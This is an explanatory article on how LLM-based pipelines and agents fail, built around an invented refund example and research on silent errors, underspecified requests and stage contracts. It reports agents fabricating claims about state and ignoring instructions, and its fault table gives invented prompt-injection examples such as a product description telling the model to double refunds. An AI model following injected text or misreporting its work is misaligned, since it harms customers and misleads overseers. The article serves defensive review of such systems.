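# Where software built around a language model fails: reviewing how it reads requests, chooses actions and shapes outputs

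## The three places where a language model can go wrong inside software

A language model is a program that responds to text with more text, having learned from very large amounts of writing which words tend to follow which. Most people use one through a chat window, but developers also put language models inside other programs, often where nobody reads the model's output before the program acts on it. The model might sort incoming mail, fill in a database record, pick the next function to run, or write the answer a customer receives. Such a program is a pipeline, a series of steps that data passes through, at least one of which is a call to a language model. The developer sets some of the steps, and the model may choose others.

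Ordinary software mostly fails because of errors in its code, and it often stops with an error message when it does. Software built around a language model can also fail when its code is correct, because the model misread the request, chose the wrong action or described the result wrongly, so a reviewer has to check all three.

### How a request travels through a pipeline

The model only turns text into text. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, builds prompts, parses replies, runs tools and keeps context.

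When a request comes in, the harness assembles a prompt, which usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, any records or documents the program has looked up, and some of the earlier conversation. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text and replies. Code then parses the reply, extracting the parts the program needs. Developers often ask the model for JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, to make this easier. If the reply contains a tool call (a structured request that the harness run a function with given arguments), the harness runs the function and adds the result to the context. It may then call the model again, and may do so after each later tool call. At the end, a person or another program receives the written result.

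In conventional software, the programmer fixes the order of these steps. An agent is a pipeline in which the model repeatedly chooses what to do next. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exchange between harness and model determines the order of an agent's steps while the program runs. Reading the code is therefore not enough to know what the program will do.

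In an invented example, a shop's customer has two blue items on one order, one at £40 and one at £90, and writes, "the blue one arrived broken, please refund me like last time". The shop refunds damaged items within 30 days, and a member of staff must approve any refund above £50. The shop's pipeline extracts a record from the message (which order, which item, what is wrong with it, what the customer wants), decides what to do, calls a payment tool and writes a reply.

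A human clerk would probably write back and ask which blue item the customer meant. The answer matters because a £40 refund can go out automatically, while a £90 refund has to wait for staff. A record that names one of the two items therefore partly decides the case before any decision step runs. "Like last time" is also unclear, since it might mean store credit, a refund without sending the item back, or only that the shop paid last time and should do so again.

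### Three stages and four kinds of fault

Input interpretation is the stage where the model infers what the user wants from a request and its surrounding text. Decision logic is the stage where the model, code, or both choose an action, a branch, or a tool and its arguments. Output mediation is the stage where the model words, formats, summarises or converts a result for a person or another program.

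The stages are functions to review and need not be separate components. A single call in the refund pipeline could read the message and return a finished payment request along with a draft reply. That call would still have picked an item, chosen to pay and worded a promise to the customer, but there would be no extracted record to inspect and no visible decision. Code can also take over a stage without making the others safe. For example, code might send every amount above £50 to staff. If the model fills in £40 for the £90 item, that check will work correctly and still let the wrong refund through.

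*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) divides failures differently, sorting fifteen modes into three groups: input and context, reasoning, and system and operation. The scheme is conceptual and rests on no new data, but Vinay explains why it matters to identify the stage at which a failure begins. When a prompt is ambiguous, the model settles on one interpretation without requesting clarification. Because the result looks logical, investigators tend to blame the model's reasoning when the confusion was in the input.

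Four kinds of fault can enter at any of the three stages:

- An error is a reading, choice or wording that contradicts the request, the data or the rules in the prompt.
- An injected instruction is text in material that the model should treat as data but follows as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- An unsupported assumption is a detail the model supplies that neither the request nor the available data supports.
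- Semantic drift is a change of meaning that creeps in when the pipeline restates, summarises or edits content, or hands it from one stage to the next.

In the refund case they might look like this.

| Kind of fault | Input interpretation | Decision logic | Output mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The record gives the reason as "changed mind", though the message says the item arrived broken | The model pays £90 without staff approval | The reply confirms £90 when the tool paid £40 |
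| Injected instruction | The customer pastes in an email containing "mark this customer as approved", and the record says approved | A line in a product description tells the model to double all refunds, and it does | A note on the order tells the model to add a web link, and the reply contains it |
| Unsupported assumption | The record names the £40 item, though the message fits both | The model chooses store credit because of "last time", with no earlier refund on file | The reply promises the money within three days, a figure that appears nowhere in the policy or the tool's result |
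| Semantic drift | "Arrived broken" becomes "has a fault", which no longer places the damage before delivery | "Needs staff approval" becomes "inform staff" in the model's plan, and the payment goes ahead | The tool returns "refund submitted", and the reply says the money is in the customer's account |

The rows overlap. Changing "submitted" to "in your account" is clearly an error as well as drift, and it could also count as an unsupported assumption. The labels are useful because a reviewer needs different evidence for each one. A reviewer can find an error by checking the source data, and an injected instruction by knowing where each piece of text in the prompt came from. To identify an unsupported assumption, the reviewer has to look for anything that backs the detail and find nothing. The reviewer can see drift only by comparing both versions side by side.

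A failure in any of the twelve cells can occur without raising an exception. The pipeline runs to the end, the payment tool returns a success code and the customer gets a polite message. A silent error is a wrong result that looks normal and raises no exception or warning.

### Evidence from bug reports

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct count of how such faults surface. They studied four open-source projects. Codex and Gemini CLI are coding agents that people run from a command line, and LangChain and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents. The researchers collected all 32,373 "issues", or problem reports, filed on the projects' public trackers up to April 2026. Keyword filters cut these to 11,288 bug reports in which reproducing the problem involves a call to the model, and a further filter kept the 3,037 with enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers read these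 by hand and kept 255 (8.4% of the 3,037) in which the bug appeared only through the combination of a particular kind of reply from the model and the way the harness handled it.

Silent errors were the most common symptom, accounting for 108 of the 255 boundary bugs. Another 71 bugs caused crashes, 34 produced an error message instead of the normal output, 33 caused retry loops in which the agent repeated much the same action to no effect, and 9 caused hangs. Users who caught a silent error generally did so by comparing the agent's account with other evidence, such as the log of tool calls or the state of their files.

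The researchers also classified what the model did to trigger each bug. The last column below totals the silent errors across the four projects.

| What the model did | Bugs | Silent errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a task instruction in an otherwise acceptable reply | 67 | 54 |
| Called an existing tool with an argument value that the tool or harness could not handle | 62 | 9 |
| Replied in a format that the parser did not expect | 49 | 19 |
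| Took a valid action that the harness could not coordinate, end or recover from | 23 | 1 |
| Claimed an observation or state that did not match the facts | 20 | 18 |
| Returned an empty reply | 12 | 3 |
| Produced or fetched more text than the context could hold | 11 | 4 |
| Named a tool or argument that does not exist | 11 | 0 |

The failures in the top two rows are nearly equal in number but behave very differently because of what code can check. A harness mostly checks form. If a refund prompt tells the model to pass anything above £50 to staff, the model may instead return a payment of 90.00 against a valid order number. Every field is present and has the right type, so the payment passes the tool's checks, and the harness cannot detect from the reply that the model ignored an instruction. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for their 54 silent cases: a model that ignores an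 instruction can still return fluent, well-formed text that meets the harness's requirements for form. The other 13 came to light because the ignored instruction changed the program's flow, for instance by making an agent delegate its task repeatedly. Fabricated claims stay silent for the same reason, in 18 cases out of 20.

Suppose the model sends the amount as "ninety pounds" where the payment tool expects a number. What the user sees depends on which piece of code fails, and the four projects differ a good deal here. LangChain often passes the exception upwards, and 11 of its 12 argument bugs were crashes. Gemini CLI often returns the tool's error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 argument bugs became retry loops. CrewAI often shows the raw error as the tool's output, which accounts for 5 of its 7 argument bugs. Because the same mistake by the model produces three different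 symptoms, a symptom is weak evidence about what the model did.

Tighter format checks would therefore fix only some of these failures. They would turn some crashes into clean rejections and would probably catch some of the 19 silent cases in the third row. They would not catch the £90 payment, because its format was valid.

A silent error harms the later steps of a pipeline as well as the person at the end of it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on e-commerce workflows. It replayed a recorded run up to a chosen point, inserted one of three things, and let the model continue freely: the correct value from a tool, a plausible but wrong value in the expected format, or a visible failure. Across ten models, the silently wrong value cut task success to roughly half of what it was with the correct value, and it was consistently harder to recover from than the visible failure.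 The wrong value in these tests came from a tool, not a model, so a stage can inherit a fault it did not cause. The same thing happens when the refund pipeline's decision step receives a record with the wrong item in it.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 1,030 execution traces from seven agent frameworks and identifies 170 confirmed silent failures, which it classifies partly by the stage at which they entered. Both datasets cover security tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about refunds or document work.

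### How far the counts can carry

The 8.4% reported by Chen and colleagues is a share of discussed issues, not of runs. None of their figures are failure rates, because nobody knows how many requests the four projects handled without trouble. All four projects are open source, and the two finished products among them are coding tools. Closed products often have no public issue tracker to study. Two authors independently labelled a 5% sample of the issues, then divided up the rest and discussed only the uncertain or conflicting cases, so most issues got their first label from one annotator.

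A user has to notice a silent error before reporting it, so the 108 presumably leave out many that nobody caught. The study also filtered issues by discussion. It kept Codex and Gemini CLI issues that had a linked code change or at least three commenters besides the reporter, and used other thresholds for the two frameworks. A crash that affects hundreds of people gathers comments easily, and one LangChain crash drew 81, but a bug can also produce a long thread because it is baffling. On balance, the silent share is more likely too low than too high, but the study cannot establish this.

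Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found a much smaller share of silent failures. They labelled 1,268 bug-related posts and code snippets about agents, most of them from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Crashes made up 60.6% of the effects there and 47% on the code-hosting site GitHub, while "silent fail" accounted for only 1.6% and 5.6%. Two differences explain much of the gap. Their sample covers every sort of bug that developers meet while building an agent, including wrong library versions and bad configuration, which tend to cause obvious failures and have little to do with the model's output. They also count incorrect output separately (16.6% and 14.9%), and many of those cases would be silent errors under the definition above. The two studies are compatible, since most bugs in this kind of software are ordinary ones that fail visibly, while those that depend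 on the model's reply are much more often silent.

### The 2024 baseline and what later studies add

*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2024), by Shao, Huang and colleagues, is the earlier survey that much of this work builds on or disputes. They picked 100 open-source applications, in the versions current on 22 May 2024, that combine a language model with retrieval, where the program looks up relevant passages in a document store and adds them to the prompt. From more than 3,000 issue reports, they confirmed 320 user-reported defects, then searched the applications by hand for more of the same. They found 546 defects in total, in 18 patterns, and 77 of the 100 applications had more than three types.

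They studied integration failures, in which each component works by itself but the combination does not. They counted a failure only if changing how the components interact would mitigate it, without retraining the model or patching somebody else's library. Of the applications, 83% failed to validate the format of what they passed to the model. One document-chat program treated a scanned PDF as an empty file and failed to give meaningful answers. On the output side, 26% had trouble because the model's output did not fit what the next component required.

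Some of these findings are out of date. Prompts exceeded the model's context limit in 85% of the applications, slightly more than the share with missing input checks. One application reached its limit of 4,096 tokens (roughly, word fragments) after three or four exchanges, but current models accept far longer prompts. Newer models are less likely to have fixed the problem of missing input checks, since a longer context does not make an unreadable scan readable. The figures describe software from 2024, 82% of which used GPT models, so they can't be taken as current rates.

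Later work has mostly moved from whole applications to root causes and the underlying frameworks. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 faults drawn from 13,602 issues and code changes in 40 repositories. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was mismatched data schemas, where one side produced data in a format that the other did not accept. Changes in the software that the agents depend on came next, at 21.9%. The paper attributes both to the conflict between text that a model generates probabilistically and interfaces that accept no variation. When 145 developers were asked about the paper's list of fault types, 83.8% of respondents said it covered the faults they had encountered. Some of the others wanted more on semantic failures, a category that would include silent errors.

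Automated tools can now count poor practices in the code that calls a language model. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) defines nine practices that make problems more likely but are not themselves bugs, such as accepting free text where the program needs structured output, or failing to pin the model version. The paper's scanner found at least one of them in 73.5% of 692 open-source systems. It misses some cases (recall was 71.8% in a hand-checked sample), and it reads only source code, so it cannot check what a model actually replied.

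The frameworks also have bugs. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks. The layer that connects to the model had the most, about 25%, and developers added tests with only 47% of the fixes in that layer. All 409 are bugs in the frameworks themselves. The paper separates these from bugs in applications built on a framework, and both from task-level failures, in which the code works as intended but the agent still gets the job wrong. If a pipeline with no defect in its code refunded the wrong blue item, that would be a task-level failure.

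## Mapping what the model reads, decides and writes

Task-level failures can occur without any bug in the code, so a review starts with a pipeline map, which is a table showing what text goes into each call to the model and what the reply can change. To build it, the reviewer finds each call, identifies the text it sends to the model, follows each part of the reply to the code that uses it, and notes what that code can do.

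### Finding the calls and following the text

Calls to the model can be hard to find because developers often wrap them in helper functions. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 40 open-source agents and found 1,226 places that might call a model. Matching the helper functions to the calls behind them reduced these to 496. The same call can also do different jobs, such as planning for one part of the program and summarising for another, and the map needs an entry for each job.

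For each call, the reviewer lists everything in the prompt and who could have written it. *Large Language Models as Software Components* (Weber, 2024) records whether a user, the program or another model supplied each part of a prompt. That is useful, but a review also has to consider who originally wrote the text, because anyone who can get text into a prompt can try to hide an instruction there. For example, the program inserts the product description into a refund prompt, but an outside vendor may have written it.

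A reply often contains several outputs with different uses. Weng and colleagues split the replies from their 496 calls into 917 outputs and traced each one through the code. AI agents did most of this work, and human reviewers checked every step, in full or by sampling. They found that 48% of outputs could decide what the program did next or could run as code. No user saw 71% of them before they took effect, because only the program or other models used them. These figures describe what an output can reach, not how often it changes a run.

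The map should show whether each output controls a branch, a tool argument, a stored value or a displayed sentence. In the study, 57% of outputs had at least two kinds of use. Weber's scheme assigns each component one main consumer, which keeps the table short but would hide the other uses.

The reviewer then checks what the code that receives the model's output can do without human approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests rating each tool low, medium or high risk according to whether it can write data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The guide lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person until the agent has proved reliable.

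Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, may be rare overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts them at 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls. However, Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. The overall rate may not apply to a refund pipeline, where almost every case ends with an email to a customer.

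### Inputs and outputs that maps leave out

A map that lists only the developer's instructions and the user's message will miss much of what the model reads. Microsoft's security guidance lists plugins, retrieved data, memory and external services among the ways unsafe input can enter. In the refund pipeline, these sources include product descriptions, results from the payment tool and notes from earlier cases. Tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and how to call it, are also easy to miss because the harness often adds them automatically. If another company runs a tool, that company may be able to change the description without the shop noticing.

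Maps also omit outputs, especially those that end up in logs or later prompts. A note saved on the customer's account has no immediate effect, but the model may read it the next time that customer asks for a refund "like last time". A wrong reason in a log can mislead staff investigating a complaint. Weng and colleagues found model-to-model chains of up to 12 steps. When they included outputs that reached a decision through such a chain, the share that could steer the program rose from 48% to 54%.

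Microsoft's threat-modelling guide, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026), recommends mapping the system as it actually runs, since design documents tend to simplify it. A reviewer can do this by saving a complete prompt exactly as the harness sends it and labelling every passage with its possible authors. Any passage the map does not account for is a missing input. The reviewer can find missing outputs by searching the database, logs and later prompts for text from the model's reply.

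### Deciding which fields the model may fill

Once the map lists every output, the reviewer can ask whether the model should produce each one. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a simple way to decide. The team had built a prototype that turned shift logs from an industrial site into structured summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. It used a single prompt to generate the whole summary from the full log. Every summary was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section.

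The team listed every output field in a spreadsheet next to its source in the log. If a field matched a single value already in the input, they marked it "deterministic", meaning code had to copy it. This group included timestamps, entry numbers and the severity level the operator chose. They marked fields that needed interpretation, such as the type of event or whether a problem was still active, "llm_required". This took hours, and more than half the fields were deterministic.

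In the rebuilt pipeline, code copies the deterministic fields from the source into the final record, and the model answers specific questions about each log entry. The code then adds only the answers to those questions. If the model also returns a wrong value for a copied field, the code keeps the source value and logs the difference. A refund pipeline could treat the price the same way, so if the model returned £900 for a £90 item, the code would still use £90.

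The share of summaries with all required sections rose from 0% to 47%, then to 73% and finally 100%. The later gains came from logs in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. The pipeline had been leaving sections empty, so the team made it write an entry listing what it had examined and stating that it had found nothing. This entry helps the next crew tell a quiet shift from a software failure, but code now fills the sections that used to fail the test. The test does not measure whether the model classified events correctly. The team also used only 15 synthetic logs and did not check its field categories with subject experts. The results are good evidence for letting code copy known values, but they provide little evidence about the quality of the judgements left to the model.

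Taking the model out of a step makes it predictable and easier to test. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, note that ordinary unit tests still work on the conventional code around a model. The main argument against removing the model is that rules written in code handle free text badly. A rule that looks for the word "broken" will miss a customer who writes "it came in two pieces". OpenAI's guide recommends agents for work that involves nuanced judgement (such as approving refunds), unwieldy rules or a lot of unstructured text. For other work, it says a deterministic solution may be enough.

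The choice between model and code is usually made field by field. Understanding the complaint needs a model, but code can check whether 30 days have passed. Code can also limit the model's options without making the choice. In one component of *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model expands terms using entries from a fixed dictionary, so code can check every insertion. The refund pipeline could likewise accept only item numbers from the customer's order. That would prevent a refund for something the customer never bought, though the model could still choose the wrong blue item.

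### The refund pipeline as a map

Suppose the refund pipeline calls the model three times. The first call extracts a record from the message, the second chooses an action and writes a case note, and the third writes the reply. For now, the model fills in every field, and the £50 approval rule exists only as a sentence in the prompt.

| Output | What the model reads, and who could have written it | What it controls | What the next code can do | Can the shop undo it? | Who should decide |
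|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item (call 1) | Message (customer, or anyone the customer quotes); order and product details (shop, suppliers) | Stored value used by every later step | Open a case for that item | Yes, until it pays | Model lists every item that fits; code asks the customer if there are several |
| Reason (call 1) | The same text as for the item | Branch: damaged goods or ordinary return | Apply the rules for damaged goods | Yes, until it pays or refuses | Model, from a fixed list |
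| Action (call 2) | Record (model); policy (shop); earlier notes (staff, model); tool descriptions (payment company) | Branch: ask, refund, refuse or pass to staff | Start a payment or close the case | A refusal, yes; a payment, only with the customer's help | Model proposes; code applies the 30-day and £50 rules |
| Amount (call 2) | The same text as for the action | Tool argument | Send that sum from the shop's account | Only if the customer returns the money | Code, from the price paid |
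| Case note (call 2) | The same text as for the action | Stored value and later prompts | Add it to the customer's history | Yes, but later cases may already have used it | Model writes the explanation; code adds amounts and dates |
| Reply (call 3) | Message (customer); record (model); payment result (payment company) | Displayed sentence | Email it without a member of staff reading it | No, the shop can only send a correction | Model writes the wording; code adds the amount and payment status |

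Code alone can determine the refund amount, but only after the item has been identified, so identifying the wrong item still leads to a wrong refund.

### Writing a stage contract

A stage contract is a written statement of what a stage may receive, what it may do and what must be true of its result. The idea comes from design by contract, an older method in which programmers state what must hold before and after a piece of code runs. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, applies this method to every call to a model, but notes that the model will satisfy the contract only with some probability. The program therefore has to check the result and have a plan for when the check fails.

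A contract for the refund pipeline's decision stage might read:

- Preconditions: the record names one item, the item belongs to the order, the order belongs to the customer, and the shop has a delivery date on file.
- Permitted actions: ask the customer a question, request a refund, refuse the request, or pass the case to staff.
- Result, checked by code: any refund equals the price paid minus earlier refunds on the item, the customer asked within 30 days of delivery, and a refund above £50 has a staff approval number.
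- Result, needing judgement: the action responds to what the customer asked for, and any refusal is fair to the facts in the message.
- If a check fails: make no payment and pass the case to staff.

Code can establish that an item belongs to an order by looking it up, but it cannot establish whether a decision is fair in the same way. Code can also confirm that the amount in the reply matches the payment, but a sentence such as "as you changed your mind" might still misrepresent a customer whose item arrived broken. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* similarly distinguishes deterministic contracts, which guarantee a property, from empirical ones, which catch some bad outputs without proving that the rest are correct. For each property that needs judgement, the contract should name who will judge it and on what evidence, for example a member of staff reading a sample of replies next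 to the original messages.

The last line of the contract matters because a check can fail by letting everything through. STORM, a program that writes articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. Weng and colleagues found that the code then checks only whether the answer starts with "No". It therefore approves the topic if the model words a refusal any other way or writes "no" in lower case.

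It also helps to write down what enforces each rule. Weng and colleagues distinguish rules that the program only asks the model to follow, rules that code checks, and rules that the model cannot break. For example, the model cannot change a price if the payment tool looks it up itself and accepts no amount from the model. Of the rules that programs applied in the prompt, 67% depended entirely on the model following them. The 40 systems had 268 format rules that appeared only in the prompt, although code could have checked them.

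Reviewers should draft the contract before they read the existing checks, because they can easily assume the code already does everything it needs to. Weng and colleagues had one AI agent derive the expected rules for each job from a description, without seeing the code. The agent kept a rule only if a specific failure could happen without it, the rule rejected no legitimate behaviour, and no other rule covered it. Of the calls they studied, 82% had code checks both before and after, but only 5.3% met their whole expected contract. Other analysts might have written somewhat different rules, so the 5.3% is less certain than the 82%. The gap is still large enough to show that counting checks is a poor way to judge a pipeline.

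### Choosing what to review first

The shop can't review all six outputs equally closely. It can rank them by estimating how often each goes wrong, what an error costs and how much of that cost the shop or customer will never recover. The figures below are invented and describe the pipeline before any decisions move into code.

| Output | Errors per 1,000 requests | Cost of one error | Share not recovered | Expected loss per 1,000 requests |
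|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 30 | £50 | 60% | £900 |
| Amount | 1 | £810 | 50% | £405 |
| Action | 4 | £90 | 90% | £324 |
| Reason | 10 | £60 | 50% | £300 |
| Reply | 40 | £5 | 100% | £200 |
| Case note | 10 | £20 | 90% | £180 |

The item comes first, with an expected loss of 30 × £50 × 0.6 = £900. The reply ranks low even though the shop can't take back an email, because staff can correct most mistakes in it in only a few minutes.

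Microsoft's threat-modelling guide argues against multiplying likelihood by harm in this way. In a very large system, a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day, and a low likelihood can make a severe risk look unimportant. The guide recommends setting priorities by harm and using likelihood to choose the response. By that rule, the refund amount is the first priority, because a misplaced decimal point could turn £90 into £900.

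The disagreement matters less than it seems for this shop. Code can copy the amount and enforce the £50 limit, so both fixes should go in before any detailed review. They would prevent the £810 error and stop the £90 payments from skipping approval. Among the remaining outputs, the reviewer should start with the item. A wrong reason costs slightly more than a wrong item, but a wrong item is three times as likely and also gives the new checks the wrong price.

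A team with no estimates could start by checking what each output controls. Weng and colleagues recommend this as a low-effort way to set priorities, because all nine of the critical security weaknesses they found involved outputs that steered the program, became program data or ran as code. But they screened out gaps that led only to failed runs or lower quality, so this approach may work less well for ordinary mistakes.

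The shop can also use the estimates to decide which numbers are worth checking. The item would rank above the reason until the item's error rate fell from 30 to 10 per 1,000. If the shop read 500 past requests by hand, it would expect to find about 15 wrong items at the higher rate and 5 at the lower one.

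## Checking how the request is interpreted

The shop estimates that a wrong item is the most expensive error left once code controls the amount. The reviewer checks for this error by comparing the customer's request with the model's interpretation of it. Many misinterpretations start with an underspecified request, which omits a goal, context or constraint that the task needs, or states it ambiguously.

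### How a misreading arises

If a request for "the blue one" fits two items but the record has space for only one item number, the model can't report the ambiguity and will probably pick one.

If the shop has no earlier refund on file, the pipeline can't work out what "like last time" means by searching. It can look up an order or a delivery date, but not something that only the customer knows.

A model can also use the ordinary meaning of a term when the prompt defines it differently. Suppose the shop's policy counts missing parts as damage. A customer writes that the charger was missing from the box, and the model records an ordinary return because nothing was broken. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of mistake in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, using 30 short problems in digital logic. One problem redefined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B". ChatGPT-5.2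 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro ignored the new definition, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it. On another problem, Claude made this mistake too, rejecting an unusual definition of a standard circuit component.

The study used one response per problem from three models that newer ones have since replaced, and its breakdown of error types doesn't add up for two of those models. It shows that the mistake happens but gives little evidence of how often. The shop can make the mistake less likely by calling the category "damaged or incomplete", so that the name's usual meaning matches the shop's.

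Even a clear request can go wrong if the prompt contains text from another task. Chen and colleagues describe a case in Codex in which one agent handed part of its work to a sub-agent, a second agent that should do that part and report back. The harness gave the sub-agent a copy of the first agent's conversation, followed by an instruction to treat the next user message as its own task. The sub-agent instead took the copied conversation as its instructions, acted as a second coordinator and tried to delegate the work to further sub-agents.

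Default settings can limit this problem. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's main agent can create sub-agents, but by default those sub-agents cannot create more. This prevents a long chain of delegation, though a sub-agent may still work on the wrong task. OpenClaw, another agent harness, starts each sub-agent with an empty conversation unless the calling agent asks to copy its own. This keeps out stray instructions but also any useful facts in the conversation, so the calling agent has to write a complete brief.

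The refund pipeline could make a similar mistake with an old case note that reads "offer store credit". The note records what staff did in another case, but the model might take it as an instruction for this one. The confusion here would be accidental, but attackers can exploit it too.

### What agents do when information is missing

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, measured how gaps in a request affect agents. They adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings, summarising sales and repairing software, from two existing test sets. Each task has one complete version and six reduced versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context includes details such as which data source to use, and the constraints limit what the agent may do or open.

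Five models each ran in four harnesses, with three runs of every version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A run was complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps, compliant if the agent broke none of the task's restrictions, and successful if it was both complete and compliant. The last column below estimates what success would have been if users had answered the agents' questions.

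| Information in the request | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
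| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Unclear goals mostly left the work unfinished. Unclear context did too, and it also led agents to use 69% more tokens on average than with full information. Missing constraints are harder to notice. Agents completed slightly more tasks than with full information, yet none of the 2,880 runs succeeded, so a team that counted only completed tasks would miss the problem.

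The 0% should be read with care because AM-Bench scored each run against constraints that the agent had not seen. In the full version of one scheduling task, the request forbids the agent to open a validation packet, and the tool's description warns that the packet contains protected credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet follows the request but fails the compliance check.

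The researchers' instructions for writing these versions allowed such invitations, so other tasks may contain them too. A careful human assistant would probably also open the packet. When the request stated the rules, 98.7% of runs complied. The 0% therefore shows that agents can't be relied on to infer an unstated restriction or to ask whether one exists, but it doesn't measure how often they break rules they know about.

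AM-Bench also gave no reply when an agent asked a question. This matters most when the goal is missing. One such request names a file and lists some restrictions but doesn't specify what to do with the file. Asking is the right response, yet the benchmark counts the task as incomplete.

The researchers estimated the effect by replacing the result of every run in which the agent asked something with the same system's average under full information. When the goal was missing, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. This estimate is generous, because it assumes the user supplies everything missing and the agent did no damage before asking. Success was still less than half the full-information rate. When constraints were missing, success reached only 3.2%, since agents rarely asked about rules they had no reason to suspect.

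How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. Averaged over the six kinds of gap, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The best model for complete requests may be a poor choice for vague ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success with full information but the lowest averages across the six gaps. Moving from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A team should therefore test the combination of model and harness it plans to use.

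### Why a well-supported answer can still be wrong

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search for sources and write long answers with citations. To find out what people leave out of their questions, they collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent over two weeks. In 176 cases, the researcher's final question contained information that the first version lacked. This information included scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

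The team then used a model to remove these three kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. Three agents answered the full and reduced versions, and another model graded each answer on how well it met the needs behind the full question. Removing all three kinds cut average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. For example, GPT-5.4 with search tools fell from 0.610 to 0.215 on one benchmark.

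Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, hardly changed. It went from 50.5% to 50.9% for one agent and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. The third agent gave no explicit citations, so its precision could not be measured. These figures show that an answer can become much less useful without its citations getting noticeably worse. The citations were not necessarily good, however, since about half of the first agent's failed to support its claims even when the question was complete.

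One question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reviewer could confirm that every source on lung bleeding supports the answer and still not know that the user meant bleeding after tonsil surgery.

A support check compares the answer with the evidence, but the agent chose that evidence after interpreting the question. If it misread the question, it will look for evidence that fits the misreading, and the answer can still match the evidence. In the refund pipeline, the record, payment and reply can likewise all match but be for the wrong blue item, and only a comparison with the customer's message can reveal the mistake.

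As in AM-Bench, the grading used details that the agents had not seen, so some of the fall in scores was unavoidable. Some answers didn't suffer at all, and answers to one question about a mineral used to clean biogas scored higher after the team made its terms vaguer. But when all the removable details were gone, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and benchmark. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of all runs with these details removed, and the other two agents did so in 2% or less.

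### Deciding whether to ask

When a request is unclear, a pipeline can send the user a clarifying question, proceed on a stated assumption, or stop. The best choice depends on how likely a misreading is and how much harm it would do.

Let p be the chance that the model's preferred reading is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking, including the customer's time and any delay. If the pipeline acts without asking, its expected loss is p × L. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the cost is c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

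p × L > c, which is the same as p > c / L.

Suppose the model picks the wrong item in 30% of the cases where two items fit. If two items fit one request in ten, this gives the 30 wrong items per 1,000 requests in the shop's earlier estimate. Suppose also that a wrong choice between the two loses the shop £60 and that each question costs £4. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.3 × £60 = £18, which is more than the cost of a question, so the pipeline should ask. It should keep asking until the chance of error falls below £4 / £60, or about 6.7%.

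Stating an assumption helps only if the customer can correct it in time. If the pipeline sends the reply "we have refunded the £40 item" after making the payment, the expected loss is still £18. If it waits before paying and customers catch half of the wrong readings, the expected loss falls to £9, ignoring the cost of the wait. That is still more than the £4 cost of asking, and customers would have to catch more than 78% of the wrong readings before stating the assumption became cheaper.

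In three of the four conditions in Wen and colleagues' study, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap in the question. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the question was especially vague, so this doesn't show that stating them made the answers worse. Still, it means a stated assumption is weak evidence of a good answer.

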